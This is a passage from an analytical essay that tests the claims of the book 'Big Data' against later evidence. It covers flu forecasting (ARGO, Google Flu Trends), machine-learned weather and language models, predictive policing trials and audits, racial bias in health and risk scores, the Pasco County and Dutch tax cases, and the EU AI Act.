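A model that is updated continually is a better test of the 2018 diagnosis. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) describes one. Each week ARGO recalculates its weights from the previous two years of data, using past official figures as well as searches. It starts with about 100 search terms and keeps 14 on average. Yang and colleagues tested it retrospectively on data from 2009 to 2015, giving it only the official reports up to the week before each estimate. The table shows each method's average error divided by the error from repeating the previous week's official figure, so a value below 1 means the method was more accurate than repeating that figure.

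| Method | 2009–15 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Last three official figures | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last three official figures plus Google Flu Trends | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| Google Flu Trends alone | 1.83 | 5.03 |

ARGO supports Mayer-Schönberger and Ingelsson's view that a model of changing behaviour must be updated as that behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues kept ARGO's list of candidate terms fixed after 2010, as Google had done, so its advantage did not come from finding new terms. They warned that another abrupt change to the search engine would still disrupt its estimates, though they expected it to recover quickly.

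*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's published estimates from 2007 to 2015 with a rule that repeats the previous week's flu figure. The rule was more accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.20 percentage points compared with Google's 0.38. With the CDC's first-released figures in place of the final ones, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a co-author of the paper, has long argued that simple rules can beat complex models when the future is uncertain.

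Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, thought the rule did well because it adapts, not because it is simple. Suppose the usual level of flu jumps from 2% to 4%. A model with the old average built in may be about two points too low every week until someone changes it, while the rule makes that error once. Castle added that a complex model can also adapt, and that strict selection of variables can prevent overfitting. ARGO's results support her point, since its error was about a third smaller than the rule's.

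However, both ARGO and the one-data-point rule need a recent official figure. The newer models stay accurate by using data from the CDC's slow and expensive network, which Google's searches were supposed to outdo. Found data worked well only as a supplement to that network.

The failure of Google Flu Trends is stronger evidence against using messy data as a substitute for careful measurement than against predicting without knowledge of causes. Harford had argued that someone who does not know what lies behind a correlation cannot know what might make it break down. The 2009 miss supports his argument, because engineers who understood why people search might have chosen better terms. But the models that beat Google's also relied on correlation. The one-data-point rule does not model how flu spreads, and ARGO corrects itself without identifying why searches have changed.

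### Weather, language and planets

Weather forecasting is now a much more successful example of prediction from patterns. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, put a machine-learned model called AIFS into regular operation alongside its physics-based one. AIFS learned from decades of records how the weather tends to change over six hours, and it forecasts days ahead by repeating that six-hour step, without solving the equations of motion for the atmosphere. ECMWF announced that AIFS beat its physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%.

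This is good evidence that a forecaster can do without explicit causal equations, but the records AIFS learned from are far from messy. Observations don't cover the wind and temperature at every point above the Earth, so ECMWF fills the gaps by combining them with short forecasts from a physical model. AIFS learned from the result, and each new forecast starts from a picture of the current weather made the same way. The atmosphere is also steadier than the behavior of Google's users, because its physics stays the same and a forecast does not alter the weather.

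Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a better example of the value of messy data. They learn by predicting the next piece of text in trillions of words, much of it from ordinary web pages, and they do far more than the translation system that the book admired. But developers filter this text before training on it. Li and colleagues' *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared ways of filtering web text while keeping the model and training method fixed, much as Banko and Brill had kept their algorithms fixed. The best results came from removing duplicates and then keeping only the 10% of remaining documents that a quality filter ranked highest.

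Developers also train these models further on problems with known answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. A program checked the model's answers, and the training reinforced the methods that led to correct ones. As with ARGO, adding a smaller source of reliable information made a large, uneven body of data much more useful.

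A model can also predict accurately without learning the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated planets orbiting their suns. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Newton's law explains such orbits by a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned an equivalent rule, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the forces, then searched for a simple formula that matched its predictions. The formula they found was not Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

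The network supports the book's claim that people can predict well without knowing why, and it was good enough for a user who only wanted to know where a planet would be next. But what the network learned did not carry over even to the forces on those planets, whereas Newton's law also applies to falling apples and the tides. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, under which a system must have a causal model only if it can cope with a wide range of changes.

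## Predictions about people: trials, audits and legal cases

### Profiling and false alarms

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier hoped that big data would make profiling fairer. In their extract in Popular Science, they write that ordinary profiling judges a person by a trait he shares with a group, and that predictions about specific individuals would free us from this "guilt by association". They saw the great danger in punishing people for predicted acts, which they thought would deny free will.

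The hope is doubtful because a statistical prediction about one person is based on what happened to other people with similar records. More data can make that group narrower, but the prediction still comes from a group. The fear for free will assumes that the predictions would be very accurate. When Cukier explained the problem to Big Think, he imagined knowing with 98% accuracy that someone was likely to shoplift in the next year.

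When the predicted act is rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. The book's example is a Homeland Security project that looked for would-be terrorists and was reportedly 70% accurate. Suppose this means it flags 70% of attackers and clears 70% of everyone else. If it screened a million people, ten of them attackers, it would flag seven attackers and about 300,000 innocent people. At 98% accuracy it would catch nearly all ten, but would still flag about 20,000 innocent people. That many false alarms might be tolerable if a flag led only to a second passport check, but not if it led to detention.

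### Forecasting where crime will happen

Cukier told Business Insider that the results of sending patrols to predicted trouble spots were "in some cases impressive". The best evidence for this is in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), which tested the method behind PredPol, a commercial program. Five of the paper's seven authors held stock in the company that sold PredPol, and two of those five had co-founded the company. The remaining two authors worked for the police forces that took part.

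The method divides a city into squares 150 metres across and treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, which have aftershocks. The expected rate of crime in a square at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-run crime rate, and the sum adds a term for each earlier crime there, which happened at time tᵢ. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. Each day the program re-estimated these numbers from the past year's reports and listed the 20 squares with the highest rates.

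The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013, with 124 to 234 test days in each. Every day the program and a human crime analyst each marked squares on a map of the division, and a random draw decided which map the officers got. The officers did not know that the maps came from two sources. The program's squares contained 4.2% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on the days its map was used, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' squares on their days. Mohler and colleagues also reported that patrols in the program's squares reduced crime by 7.4%. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, explains this figure as the reduction per thousand minutes of patrol. Patrols in the analysts' squares had less than half that effect, and it was not statistically significant.

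The comparison of accuracy is convincing because the program and the analysts had the same task, and the map sent out each day was chosen at random. The figure for crime reduction is less secure because the time officers spent in the squares was not randomized. They went there when they had time to spare, so a quiet day could have both more patrolling and less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing. But this would have happened on the analysts' days too, so it does not easily explain why the program did better.

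*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) cites another field trial, from 2014, in which police who used predictions reduced property crime no more than police who used ordinary maps of crime hot spots. That trial may have been too small to detect a difference, and some of the police did not carry out the programme as planned. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020.

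Journalists later checked the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions from 2018 matched a reported crime, a success rate below half a percent. A low rate is expected whoever chooses the squares, because they are small and a shift is short, so nearly all of them will be empty. The program did little better by the same measure in Los Angeles, where at most about one square in a hundred contained a target crime.

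A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the program anticipated. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) puts this at 34 of 336, or 10%, and calls it only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. Nobody in Plainfield was making a competing map, so the audit cannot show whether an analyst would have done better. The police there told The Markup that they had hardly used the software, and they dropped it. Their contract listed a first-year fee of $20,500. In September 2023 *Wired* reported that the company, by then called Geolitica, would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking hired its engineers but did not buy the code that made the predictions.

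### How a forecast can feed itself

A forecast can also distort the records that later forecasts depend on. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug use, but police have patrolled one more heavily and recorded 60 offences there, against 40 in the other. A program that treats these records as a measure of crime sends the next patrol to the first district. The officers record ten more offences there and none in the second district, because they didn't patrol it. The forecast for the first district rises, so the next patrol goes there too. After ten such patrols, the record is 160 to 40, though drug use is still the same in both districts.

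Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated this with police records from Oakland, California. They applied a national health survey to a model of the city's population and estimated that drug users were spread fairly evenly, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for every day of 2011. It would have directed police at Black residents about twice as often as at white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. When the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts concentrated increasingly on the same places.

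PredPol responded in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it left drug crimes out because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys provide an independent check. She thought the problem would arise with any police records that over-represent some places.

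That is true in principle, but the strength of the feedback loop depends on who discovers the crime. Police find drugs mainly where they search, but they learn about stolen cars from the owners, wherever they live. The Markup also compared predictions with arrests in 11 police departments, and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. Lum and Isaac showed how the loop can arise, but not that it had arisen among PredPol's customers.

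### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's police tried to predict which people would be involved in gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built a model that counted how often someone had been arrested with a future homicide victim or with an associate of one. This came close to literal guilt by association. In March 2013 the police gave district commanders a list of 426 people, chosen using the model's scores and intelligence from officers.

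Saunders and colleagues compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Only 0.7% of the listed people were homicide victims over the next year, though that was more than 200 times the rate among residents with no criminal record. The list included only three of the city's 405 victims.

The model predicted who would be a victim, but the police gave commanders almost no guidance on how to protect anyone, and most commanders just told officers to contact the people on the list. Those people then had more contact with the police than the comparison group but were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though that figure is based on only nine arrests. According to the police, this was because officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, a sign that someone might need protection had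 become a reason to suspect him, much as Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier had feared when they wrote about the social worker and the teenager.

Fortune (2016) reported that Hollywood, who co-wrote the study, blamed poor implementation more than the idea of prediction. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it covered only the first version of the model. Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern* reports that the list grew to almost 400,000 people and that age was the most important factor in a person's score. Chicago abandoned the list in 2019.

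### Proxies and unequal errors

An accurate prediction can still lead to unfair treatment if its target is only a proxy for what matters. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs, about equally well for Black and white patients, and treated high costs as a sign of great need.

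But Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing equally sick patients of both races would have raised the Black share of those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

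The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model that predicted costs and 26.7% under the one that predicted chronic conditions. Doctors, who could override the program for many patients, corrected only a small part of the bias.

More data would not have fixed this, and can make it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) describes when a model should leave information out. Suppose people in two districts commit crimes equally often but police make more arrests in one. Adding addresses to the model will improve its predictions of arrest but may worsen its predictions of crime. The book's advice to use as much data as possible assumes that the recorded outcome is the one the model is meant to predict.

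A score can be fair in one sense and unfair in another, even when everyone agrees on the outcome it should predict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants in a Florida county who were not charged with a new crime within two years, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a medium or high score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both races. Both findings can be true. In each group in the invented example below, 60% of the people with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do.

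| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 500 | 200 |
| Low score | 500 | 800 |
| High score, did not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 400 | 640 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 33% | 11% |

The score indicates the same risk of reoffending in both groups, but among people who don't reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely to get a high score. This happens because 40% of group A reoffend, compared with 28% of the other group. Mathematicians have proved that an imperfect score can't be fair in both ways when the groups' rates differ, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. The rates may also mislead, because they count arrests or charges, not crimes.

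Courts have not treated such scores as unlawful in themselves. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a COMPAS score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence.

### Pasco County and the Dutch tax office

The closest match to the book's penalty based on propensity is in Pasco County, Florida, where the sheriff's office kept a list of people, many of them under 18, whom it expected to commit crimes, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account by the law firm that sued the sheriff, describes deputies looking for overgrown grass, missing house numbers and unvaccinated pets to issue fines for. One deputy wrote in an email that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison".

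According to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024), deputies harassed Darlene Deegan for three years because the program had flagged her son, who was addicted to opioids, and she accumulated $3,000 in fines. The sheriff's office also kept a list of schoolchildren at risk. Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program* reports that a single D in a semester or having been the victim of a crime could put a child on the list.

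The sheriff's office denied that this was predictive policing. It told Insurance Journal (2021) that it relied on people's criminal histories and was serving the community. In December 2024, just before the trial, it settled, admitted that its visits had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights, including their right to due process, and promised never to revive the program.

The sheriff did not need big data for this. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers called the system "a glorified Excel spreadsheet". The book's guarantee of human agency might not have stopped it either. Deputies used the prediction to choose whose grass to measure, but on paper Deegan's fines were for existing violations, not predicted crimes.

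In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over childcare benefits, mostly during the 2010s. It demanded that they repay everything they had received, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and drove many deep into debt. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model counted lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor and gave officials no explanation for high scores. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax office for its handling of nationality data.

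This case partly fits the book's idea of a "dictatorship of data". Officials trusted a score that they could not question and that predicted fraud poorly. But the score only selected families for checks. The ruinous repayment demands came from a harsh reading of the law, which ministers defended and the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Better data would have spared some families, but a rule that made repayments proportionate would have spared many more.

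### The European ban and the British plans

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. In one way this goes further than the book's guarantee, which would allow such predictions as long as nobody was penalised for them.

The word "solely" considerably narrows the ban. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's. It might not cover a list like Pasco's either, since the sheriff could point to criminal records and the deputies' judgement, and a simple spreadsheet may not count as AI. The Act classes many of the policing tools it permits as high-risk, so their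 data must be checked and humans must stay in charge.

Britain, which is outside the EU, is trying to predict both who will commit crimes and where they will happen. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study, originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, that used police and probation data to look for people at risk of committing serious violence. The ministry said the study was only for research. That August the government announced £4 million for early work on a map forecasting where crime is likely, which is due to be running by 2030. The Los Angeles trial gives some support to the map. Chicago's experience is a reason to doubt the murder study, because murder is rare and most of the people it identifies would never kill anyone.

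### The case for prediction

Supporters of prediction point out that police chiefs, judges and doctors also rely on skewed records, and that nobody can rerun a judge's decision with one factor removed. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and four colleagues used records of New York bail decisions to estimate what would have happened if an algorithm had chosen whom to release. It could have cut missed court dates by up to a quarter without jailing more people, while also reducing racial disparities. This was a simulation, and judges might have ignored the algorithm's advice, but it is a serious argument against relying on human judgement alone. The hospital study also supports prediction, because changing what the algorithm predicted nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, while doctors using their own judgement had made little difference.

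But outsiders can correct a model only if they can examine it. Obermeyer's team could examine one because a hospital gave them the program's scores and patients' records. The Markup found PredPol's predictions on an unsecured server, but only one of the 38 police departments it asked had enough patrol data for an audit. The Pasco sheriff refused to release documents about his program, and a Florida appeals court ruled that this broke public records law, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which led the case. External algorithmists with access to the data, as the book proposed, would have helped in all three cases.

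Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier were right that predictions meant for prevention would be used to punish people, but they mostly expected this to happen because the predictions would be so good. In Pasco County and the Netherlands, officials did serious harm with crude predictions. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier had doubted the 70% figure for the terrorist screening project, and their warning about the "dictatorship of data" covers bad numbers, but they did not connect that warning closely enough with their fear of punishment. Their moral objection to punishing people for accurately predicted crimes still stands, but it was of little use to Darlene Deegan, who needed someone to challenge the list.
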